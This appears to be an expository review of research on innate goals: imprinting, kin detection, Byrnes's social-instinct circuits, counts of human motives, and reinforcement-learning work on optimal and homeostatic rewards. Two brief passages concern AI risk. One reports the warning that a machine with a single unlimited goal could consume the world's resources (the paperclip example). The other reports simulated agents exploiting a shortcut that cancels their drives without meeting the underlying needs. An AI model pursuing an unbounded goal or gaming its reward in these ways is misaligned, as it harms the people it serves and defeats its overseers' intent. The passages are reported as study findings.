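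The initial tendency is crude. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* explains that chicks prefer a stuffed jungle fowl to a box covered with scraps of a hen's pelt, so feather texture is not what attracts them. The head seems to matter most, though *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* notes that the original evidence for this was mostly indirect. Chicks also approach a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in darkness approach points of light that move like a walking hen, but also points that move like a cat.

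Genes affect chicks' preference for hen-like objects. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds all preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one during their first five minutes of sight, but their preferences differed by breed over the whole test.

The initial tendency and imprinting are partly separate. McCabe reports that damage to one part of the chick's forebrain eliminated learned preferences for artificial objects such as coloured boxes, but only reduced preferences for a stuffed fowl. The imprinted object is also a reward. Chicks that had spent an hour with a red or yellow object pressed a pedal to see the familiar colour, though after only 15 minutes with the object they had pressed it to see the new one.

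Byrnes proposes that when a chick sees something roughly mother-like, a detector in its brainstem trains a group of neurons elsewhere in the brain to respond to whatever the chick is seeing. Genes specify in advance where these neurons send their output, so genes can make that output rewarding without specifying what the mother looks like. In his sketch, the learning then stops for good, but real imprinting is more flexible. McCabe describes chicks that came to prefer a second object after long exposure to it, and later tended to return to the first. Chicks can also imprint on a plain coloured box, so the detector may only influence which object they learn about.

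One of Turner's readers thought imprinting was a model for how genes make many abstract things rewarding. Turner replied that a chick can see its mother, so imprinting doesn't show that genes can specify an abstract concept. He asked what simple cue could pick out the thought that someone is cheating you, and the suggestions didn't convince him.

Genes might specify a more abstract reward by starting with a simple cue that helps the brain learn others. Asterisk describes a computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues (2012) that started with a detector for one thing moving another. The model used this to learn what hands look like, then used hands to learn which way people were looking, since people tend to look at what they are handling. It shows that a fairly abstract category can be learned from a simple starting cue, but not that infants learn it this way.

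### Cues to who is a sibling

People treat their siblings differently from their friends, even though they can't see shared genes. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed that the brain estimates how closely related another person is from cues that reliably indicated kinship in our evolutionary past. The estimate affects how much people want to help that person and how disgusted they are by the idea of sex with that person.

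Lieberman and her colleagues studied two cues that someone is your sibling. The first is seeing your mother care for that person as a newborn, and the second is how long the two of you lived together as children. Only the older sibling can have seen the first, so the younger must rely on the second. People who had seen their mother with the newborn tended to be generous towards that sibling and averse to incest, however long they had lived together. Among those who had not, both reactions were stronger the longer they had lived with the sibling.

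Familiarity alone does not easily explain this pattern, because familiarity should matter to older siblings too. But the evidence is correlational. Parents often tell older children to look after the baby, and a child who has seen the baby arrive has no reason to doubt that it is a sibling.

Arthur Wolf's research on arranged marriages in Taiwan provides better evidence that growing up together can produce sexual aversion without a taboo. Some families adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. These couples were unrelated and everyone expected them to have children, but they had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who first met as adults. However, the adopted girls may have had harder childhoods, which could explain some of the difference.

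Later findings are mixed. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) found that men who had not seen their mother caring for a newborn sister were more averse to incest if the sister was within about three years of their own age, which suggests that early childhood matters most. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, women's disgust at incest was related to how long they had lived with a sister but not to how long they had lived with a brother. If living together is a cue that serves to prevent incest, time with a brother should matter more. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced relationships between siblings more than genetic relatedness did, as either Lieberman's theory or simple familiarity would predict.

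If the theory is correct, genes can make people care more about a sibling's welfare without specifying the concept "sibling". But "my mother is caring for a newborn" is itself fairly abstract to detect. A child must first recognise its mother, so this solution probably depends on an earlier process like imprinting.

### Circuits that respond to learned predictions

Byrnes's most ambitious proposal is that innate circuits can respond to another person's feelings, even though the concepts involved are learned. He last revised it in May 2026, in a preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. An earlier online version describes the steps in detail.

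The process starts with innate detectors for signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact. Any of these detectors can switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that roughly means "I am thinking about a person".

Other neurons, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, learn to predict what the innate circuits are about to do. Suppose that a spider triggers an innate burst of alarm. The predicting neurons receive signals from many cortical neurons, and strengthen their connections to those that were active just before the alarm. A standard rule for this kind of learning is:

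p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

change in wᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of one cortical neuron, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, p is the predicted alarm, s is the actual alarm and η is the learning rate. Genes do not need to specify which cortical neurons represent spiders, because the error (s − p) strengthens the right connections wherever they are. After learning, the words "there's a spider behind you" can set off the alarm without a spider in sight.

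Byrnes's account also requires the brain to control when this learning happens. If a man is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, he should not learn to fear the singer. Byrnes therefore suggests that the spider first forces him to pay attention to what he sees, and that the learning rate η is close to zero while he is daydreaming.

The next step is more speculative. A woman's brain learns to predict her own pleasure from her concept of feeling pleased. When she thinks about her friend Zoe, the signal that she is thinking about a person makes her brain briefly ignore the state of her own body. Any feeling her cortex represents at that moment is probably one she associates with Zoe. If the neurons that predict pleasure become active then, an innate circuit can treat this as a sign that Zoe is pleased. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, which lasts a fraction of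 a second and need not involve sympathy.

The circuit then turns Zoe's apparent pleasure into a reward, roughly as follows:

reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Arousal reflects how important the encounter feels. Friendliness is negative toward an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person is suffering. A friend's pleasure is therefore rewarding, and so is an enemy's pain.

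This circuit could make being liked rewarding without detecting it directly. It should respond most strongly when someone makes eye contact or starts a conversation, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. If they also seem pleased, they are probably pleased with you. Over time, the predicting neurons would learn to treat signs of being liked as rewarding, including those in a letter from someone far away.

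Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predicting neurons, fairly confident about the control of attention and the brief simulation, and much less confident about the circuit that produces the reward. He can only guess where in the brain to find the signal for thinking about a person, and nobody has shown that human brains contain the circuit. The mouse neurons that track the need for company show that the hypothalamus can make social contact rewarding, but not that it responds to what another mouse feels. A sympathetic article in Asterisk describes the theory's details as far from validated.

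### Could the value of being liked be entirely learned?

Skinner's view that approval is a secondary reinforcer avoids most of the grounding problem. Food and hugs have their own detectors, which provide a learning signal. When food and hugs follow praise, ordinary learning can make praise rewarding, wherever in the brain the concept of praise is.

On both Skinner's and Byrnes's accounts, an email that shows someone likes you is a secondary reinforcer, because people must learn what that particular email means. The accounts differ on which primary reinforcers give the email its value. For Skinner, these could all be things like food and touch, whereas for Byrnes at least one is another person's apparent pleasure.

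Byrnes argues that the desire to be liked is innate, on the grounds that young children want admiration even when it gains them nothing, and that adults would rather hear that they are secretly admired by Tom Hanks than by an obscure official who could be more useful to them. He adds that the desire seems to exist in every culture but varies greatly between people, and may be almost absent in some psychopaths. The desire could still be learned, because a learned reward can keep its value when it no longer leads to anything else, children everywhere depend on adults who are kinder when pleased, and people also differ in what they learn to enjoy.

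Researchers could test the two views on infant monkeys. They could show the monkeys a friendly expression, such as lip-smacking, and an arbitrary hand gesture, and pair each with milk equally often. If the value is entirely learned, the monkeys should work equally hard to see each one. If they worked harder to see lip-smacking, its value would not come from milk alone, though it might just be easier to learn about, as snakes are easier to learn to fear. In a stronger test, a machine would provide all the milk and warmth, and the monkeys would see lip-smacking only at other times. If they still learned a new action to see it, that would be strong evidence that its value is not entirely learned.

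Brain damage could also help to distinguish the views. If being liked has its own innate circuit, an animal with that circuit silenced from birth should not come to find approval rewarding, but should still recognise friendly behaviour and learn to value other signals that predict food. If approval gets its value in the same way as those signals, it should be hard to prevent one kind of learning without the other. This test can't be done until someone finds a candidate circuit. Byrnes suggests starting with the brainstem's face detector and studying the neurons it sends signals to.

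## How many innate goals do people have, and how many does a flexible agent need?

Researchers' counts of people's innate goals range from about four to about 100, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a single goal. It is also unclear how many innate goals an agent (an animal, person or machine that acts) needs to behave flexibly. An agent that learns well might manage with very few, since it could learn to value whatever helps it achieve them.

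### Four ways of counting

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull traced all motivation to a few bodily needs. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues give hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain as examples of his primary drives. In Hull's theory, whatever reduces one of these drives is a primary reinforcer, and everything else that people value is a secondary reinforcer, which gets its value by association. Hull's list is almost certainly too short, because animals also work for things that meet no bodily need. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without being paired with food again, whereas a secondary reinforcer usually loses its value.

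The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp counted seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (the distress of separation) and play. He identified them largely by stimulating regions deep in animals' brains and observing what the animals did. Some of this stimulation is reinforcing, since rats will work to turn on stimulation of the seeking system and to escape stimulation of the fear system. But Panksepp put hunger, thirst and the pleasures and pains of the senses in separate categories, so he did not mean the seven systems to cover every reinforcer. The seeking system also serves many goals, such as finding food, water or a mate.

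In *The Anatomy of Motivation*, Aunger and Curtis (2013) tried to deduce a complete list of human motives from evolutionary theory. An animal must survive and reproduce, and it can improve its chances of doing so through its body, its situation or its skills. Combining these possibilities gave them eight needs, which they divided into 15 motives after considering how humans live.

| Need | Human motives |
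|---|---|
| Produce copies of one's genes | Lust |
| Keep the body working | Hunger, comfort |
| Avoid dangers in the environment | Fear, disgust |
| Find and keep good sexual partners | Attract, love |
| Help children and other relatives | Nurture |
| Improve one's surroundings and resources | Create, hoard |
| Improve one's social position | Affiliate, status, justice |
| Gain knowledge and skills | Curiosity, play |

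The list leaves out reflexes, such as ducking when something large approaches, and long-term plans, such as saving for retirement. How it divides motives is also a matter of judgement. It separates fear from disgust because predators attack from outside the body and parasites from inside, yet it groups food, water and oxygen under hunger, although the body obtains and regulates them in very different ways.

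Aunger and Curtis also compared 20 of the best-known earlier lists, which named between three and 44 motives each. Only five motives appeared in most of the lists: affiliation, curiosity, self-assertion, sex and nurture. About a third of the motives appeared in just one list. Hunger is an obvious motive but was not among the five, so some of the lists were probably not meant to include bodily needs.

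Rolls estimated by far the highest total, about 100, by treating individual stimuli and events as separate reinforcers. He divides them this finely because each primary reinforcer can produce a different feeling. For example, being refused ice cream feels different from being refused a caress.

### What counts as one goal

The number of innate goals depends heavily on the unit counted, so different totals could all be correct. Aunger and Curtis treat feeding as part of a single motive, hunger. Rolls's table has six entries under taste alone. Counting the genes for taste receptors would give more than 30, because the bitter receptors alone are a family of about 30 proteins.

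We could count two desires as separate goals if an animal can satisfy one without satisfying the other. By this test, hunger and thirst are separate goals, because bread does not quench thirst. But people who have eaten one food until they are full still find other foods appealing, so the test would also make every flavour a separate goal, including flavours people have learned to like.

A better unit for counting innate goals is the connection through which genes give something its value. Bitterness then counts as one innate punisher rather than 30, because the many bitter receptors share one kind of connection. Sweetness and umami count as separate rewards, because they depend on different cells and a mutation can remove one while leaving the other.

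This unit works well for taste because biologists know the pathways, but researchers cannot yet use it to count people's social goals. Aunger and Curtis list three motives for improving one's social position, while Rolls's table has separate entries for status, group acceptance, helping kin and helping others who reciprocate. To choose between these lists, researchers would need to know which social signals genes connect to reward, and nobody has traced such connections in humans.

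### Can researchers count cell types instead?

Perhaps neuroscientists could estimate the number of innate goals from the brain's cell types. Zizhen Yao and colleagues (2023) sorted the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,300 groups by which genes were active in them. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, which make up most of Byrnes's steering subsystem, contained especially many types of neuron. If each innate goal needs its own circuit, and each circuit needs its own kinds of cell, this variety might reflect a large number of goals.

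Some of these cells serve particular goals. In mice, different groups of neurons in the hypothalamus promote eating, suppress it, and track the need for company. But neurons in the same regions also control breathing, heart rate, hormones, sleep and eye movements, and much of this involves no goal the animal could learn to pursue. A single goal may also depend on several types of cell, as hunger does.

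The retina shows why we can't count an animal's goals by counting types of neuron. A mouse's retina contains more than 100 types, but these cells process images and do not give the mouse 100 goals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons of 118 types, and few biologists would say it has 118 goals. A large number of cell types shows that genes specify a circuit in detail, whether or not that circuit sets goals.

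The number of types also depends on how different two cells must be for researchers to count them separately. This matters especially in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Yao and colleagues found that the types were more similar to each other than those in the cortex. The variety of cells is good evidence that genes specify these regions in detail. It is consistent with people having many innate goals, but also with their having a few goals that rely on complicated mechanisms.

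### The best reward for a limited learner

How many innate goals people need is a separate question from how many they have. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied it using reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which an agent learns by trial and error to get as much total reward as possible. The reward for each situation is a number set by a rule called the reward function. Engineers usually write this rule themselves, but Singh and his co-authors asked which rule natural selection would favour.

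Their answer separates reward from fitness. Fitness is how well the agent does by evolution's standard, such as how many descendants it leaves. Reward is the signal it learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest fitness on average:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens during the life of an agent learning from r, F(h) is the resulting fitness, and E is the average over many lives in the range of environments the agent might face. Fitness itself is one of the possible rewards, so the optimal reward can never do worse than fitness, and in some cases it does better.

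Singh and colleagues found such a case in a simulation. An agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations were fixed during each life but differed between lives. Each time the agent ate, its fitness rose by one and its hunger went away for one step. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

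The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a value between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best one had these values:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the important comparison is between the first two rows. When it was also thirsty, its reward was 0.04 lower per step, although thirst did not affect fitness directly. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst.

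The penalty had to be about the right size. With a much larger one, the agent kept its thirst quenched but did not eat often enough. An innate goal that is useful in moderation can therefore be harmful if it is too strong.

An agent rewarded only for eating could have learned that drinking makes eating possible, and water would then have been a secondary reinforcer. Because thirst was bad from the start, the agent didn't have to learn this in every life. It still had to learn where the water was, because the location changed from one life to the next and so couldn't be built into a fixed reward.

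A second simulation produced an innate reward for something like play. The agent could get food only by opening a box and eating at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent a slightly less negative reward for a half-open box than for other situations. The agent therefore practised opening empty boxes and already knew how to open them when the food appeared, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

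The later paper by Singh and colleagues describes an even larger effect. An agent searched for worms on a grid of nine squares, but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. After it ate one, another appeared somewhere else. The agent wrongly assumed that worms stayed where it had found them before. The researchers let the reward depend partly on eating and partly on this measure:

1 − 1/c

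Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, so the measure rewards the agent for doing something it has not done recently. The best reward function gave this measure a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Agents with this reward ate about 409 worms in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate about 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they kept going back to places where they expected to find a worm.

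These results explain why natural selection might make novelty rewarding even though novelty does not feed an animal. They are weaker evidence about how many goals an animal needs, because the researchers chose in advance what the reward could depend on. In the first simulation, for example, the search could only find rewards that depended on hunger and thirst.

### Why not make descendants the only goal?

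A single innate goal of having many descendants would be a very poor signal to learn from, even though natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. People usually live for well over a decade before having a child, and most have only a few children. If rewards came only at births, a parent could hardly learn which of the millions of things they had done since infancy had helped. A child who ate something poisonous might die before getting any reward at all.

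Most learning programs also give less weight to later rewards. Singh and colleagues' agents multiplied the value of a reward by 0.99 for every step they had to wait for it, so a reward 1,000 steps away was worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, times as much as an immediate one. If each step were a minute, a reward less than 17 hours away would have almost no value, and a birth in nine months would have even less. Discounting less would help, but the agent would still have to work out which of its earlier actions had led to the reward.

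The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent that already understood the world perfectly would do best with the single goal of maximising its expected number of descendants. It would eat only when eating served that goal. Agents that lack this understanding benefit from caring about food and sex directly. People's use of contraception suggests that humans want sex for its own sake, and not only to have children.

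### How many needs can produce one reward

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) combined reinforcement learning with Hull's idea that animals act to reduce their needs. In their homeostatic model, an agent keeps its body close to a desired state. Each need has a set point, such as a desired level of water. The agent's drive is its overall distance from its set points, and a reward is a fall in drive.

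Suppose that food and water both have a set point of 10, and that drive is the sum of the squared distances:

drive = (10 − food)² + (10 − water)²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's ideal food and water levels are both 10. With a food level of 4 and a water level of 8, its drive is 6² + 2² = 40. Eating 3 units of food lowers the drive to 3² + 2² = 13, a reward of 27. Drinking 2 units of water lowers it only to 6² + 0² = 36, a reward of 4, so the animal should eat first.

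The model also explains why food becomes less rewarding as an animal eats. A second helping of 3 units would raise its food level from 7 to 10 and give a reward of 9. A third would raise the level to 13 and give a reward of −9, so overeating would be a punisher. Genes would not have to specify each of these values, because they all follow from the set point and the formula.

A real animal cannot wait for its blood to absorb a meal before learning from it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore proposed that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how much a food will reduce the drive. This fits the observations that food placed directly in the stomach is only weakly rewarding and that animals like the taste of saccharin.

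A person could have 100 innate goals and one overall reward signal. A set point for temperature would add a third squared distance to the sum, and each further need would add another. The model fits bodily needs best, though. It is less obvious what the set point for a beautiful face would be, or how the brain would measure the distance from it.

### Is a single reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward, where reward is a single number at each moment. In one of its examples, an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to find beaches, understand tides, make tools and persuade people to help. In principle, then, a single simple goal could lead to very flexible behaviour in a rich environment. But this is a thought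 experiment, and it doesn't show how long an agent would take to learn all this from pebbles.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues that humans and other animals have several goals that no single number can fully represent. They objected to the suggestion that a reward could be a weighted combination of goals, because some sensible compromises are not the best choice under any set of weights.

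Suppose an animal with no food or water can make one of three trips. The first brings 10 units of food, the second brings 10 units of water, and the third brings 4 units of each. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the trips are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two is worth at least 5, so the animal never chooses the third, even though it may be the only trip that keeps the animal alive.

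This is a good objection to adding up amounts of food and water, but not to using a single number. In the homeostatic model with set points of 10, the animal starts with a drive of 200. Either of the first two trips reduces the drive to 100, while the third reduces it to 72. The third trip earns the largest reward, 128, because the model squares the distance from each set point, which gives severe shortages disproportionate weight.

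Vamplew and colleagues also point out that the value of food or drink changes with hunger and thirst. They write that part of the prefrontal cortex may represent different rewards in a common currency, but that the rewards' relative values keep changing. This too is compatible with a single reward, if that reward depends on the state of the body. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that neither the number of drives nor their changing weights refutes the idea of a single reward.

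Hamidi and Deacon think the real difficulty is that some needs are limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. For example, an animal might have to gather food while keeping its average risk of death below a certain level. Foraging all day may be too dangerous and hiding all day brings no food, so its best strategy may be to choose between them at random, foraging half the time. But an agent that maximises the average of a single reward always has at least one best strategy without randomness, so no such reward can require the animal to mix the two. The mathematics is sound, but it is unclear whether animals have strict limits of this kind. An animal that accepted slightly more risk for much more food might leave more descendants.

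The best argument for keeping needs separate is that an agent that has learned only how good or bad something was overall cannot easily adjust when its needs change. Robinson and Berridge's rats could approach the lever as soon as they lacked sodium only because they remembered that the lever predicted salt, not just that it was bad.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal goals, but they consider it more practical to build them in. They also warn that a machine with one unlimited goal could be dangerous, and compare the pebble collector to an imaginary AI that uses up all the world's resources to make paperclips. That danger is a reason for engineers to give a machine several goals, but not evidence that it would need them to be intelligent.

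### Experiments with several needs

Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of building an agent with several needs. Their simulated agents had to keep bodily variables near their set points by finding different resources. One agent learned from a single measure of how well it was meeting all its needs. The other had a separate module for each need, which learned to meet only that need. Each module scored every possible action, and the agent chose the action with the highest total.

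The agents with separate modules met their needs better, adapted more easily when the environment changed, and coped better as the researchers added needs. They also explored without instruction, apparently because an agent would leave what it was doing when another need had gone unmet for a while.

The experiment shows that an agent with several goals may benefit from learning about each separately. It does not show that having more goals is better, because both kinds of agent had the same needs. The result weakens the case for a single reward signal but does not refute it, because an agent with a single signal might catch up with more time or a better way of learning.

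Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a computer could find useful innate drives by trial and error, somewhat as evolution does. The agents had to solve simple puzzles with keys and doors. Each agent had four needs, which it could reduce by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. It earned a reward for solving a puzzle and, as in the homeostatic model, another when the weighted sum of its squared needs fell. The search adjusted each need's weight, how much an event reduced it and how fast it returned.

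Metoyer then tested the selected drives on a puzzle that was not used in the search. Each agent's score was its average success rate over all of training.

| Reward used in training | Average score | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the puzzle only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Solving the puzzle, plus novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Solving the puzzle, plus the four drives found by search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
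| Solving the puzzle, plus drives designed by hand around the key and the locked door | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

A few general drives therefore helped a lot, but drives suited to the puzzle helped more. On another puzzle, where the hand-designed drives also responded to general events, agents with the searched drives did better than agents with the hand-designed ones (scores of 0.349 and 0.073). The comparison with the hand-designed drives is only descriptive, and only one of the puzzles was new to the search.

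The drives found by the search were also vulnerable to a shortcut. On one of the puzzles from the search, Metoyer added an action that set all the needs to zero without penalty, as if an animal could switch off its hunger without eating. The agents' average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents without any extra drives. The search had never included this shortcut, so it had not favoured drives that resisted it. Drugs may act on human rewards in a similar way, since they can produce pleasure without meeting the needs that the rewards evolved to serve.

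### Goals that people set for themselves

People also pursue goals that could not be innate, such as running a marathon in under four hours. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield (2019) argue that an agent can treat a goal like this as a set point, so that getting closer to it is rewarding, as eating is for a hungry animal. A runner who finishes in 3:59 may be delighted and one who finishes in 4:01 disappointed, although the physical benefit to each is almost the same.

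Juechems and Summerfield developed this idea because laboratory experiments can be misleading about where value comes from. In those experiments, the experimenter decides what earns juice or money, but in everyday life the brain has to work out how valuable an event is without anyone assigning rewards. They suggest that it does so by comparing its current state with its goal states.

If they are right, even a few innate goals could support an unlimited number of acquired ones. But an agent that can adopt any goal still needs a reason to choose one over another. The runner may want to be healthy, to impress friends or to find out what she can do, and any of these reasons may depend on an innate reward. People who can set their own goals therefore need fewer innate ones, but they probably still need some.

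### What the minimum depends on

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) measured how the value of an extra goal changes as an agent becomes better at planning. The researchers reused the worm-hunting grid, but this time the agent could always see the worm. Without an extra reward, the agent headed for the worm only if it could plan far enough ahead to reach it, which took at most eight steps. The researchers varied how many steps ahead it could plan and tested whether a reward for doing something it had not done recently would help.

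An agent that could not plan acted at random, so the extra reward made no difference. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead already behaved perfectly without it. The extra reward helped agents between these extremes, and some of them did as well as agents without it that could plan two steps further. More goals can therefore compensate for limited foresight.

A better reward only partly compensates for a limited memory. When Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, the agent with the best reward ate about 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for an agent that moved at random and 0.115 for one that could remember where it had already looked.

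Lifespan matters because learning takes time. As Singh and colleagues point out, a suitable learner in a stable environment would find the best behaviour from fitness alone if it had enough time. It would learn that water is useful in the same way it learned everything else. An animal that dies after a few days without water does not have time to learn this way. Adults feed and protect human infants for years, so infants can leave more to learning than an animal that must look after itself from birth. But an infant still needs some reason to suck, to cry when it is cold and to stay near its caregivers.

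An innate goal is worth having if it helps in nearly all the places where an agent might live. Thirst is useful because every human needs water, whereas an innate desire to visit a particular spring would be useless to anyone born elsewhere. Innate goals are also better than learning for avoiding dangers that kill at the first mistake, unless the agent can learn from a milder experience or from others, as rhesus monkeys learn about snakes from other monkeys.

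Too many innate goals can also be a problem. In *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, Kingsford (2022) argues that robots should learn social skills from a few cues that may be innate in humans, such as facial expressions and tone of voice. He expects that fewer cues would make learning too slow and that more would let the designer's assumptions limit what the robot learns. He did not train a robot to test these predictions, but the first simulation shows the same risk of adding goals, since agents ate less when the thirst penalty was too strong.

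There is therefore no fixed minimum number of innate goals for a flexible agent. One could be enough for an agent that understood the world or had unlimited time to learn about it. Animals have neither, and the simulations suggest why they do better with several goals. The simulations do not show whether humans need 15 or 100, because the simulated agents had only a few needs and lived in worlds far simpler than ours.
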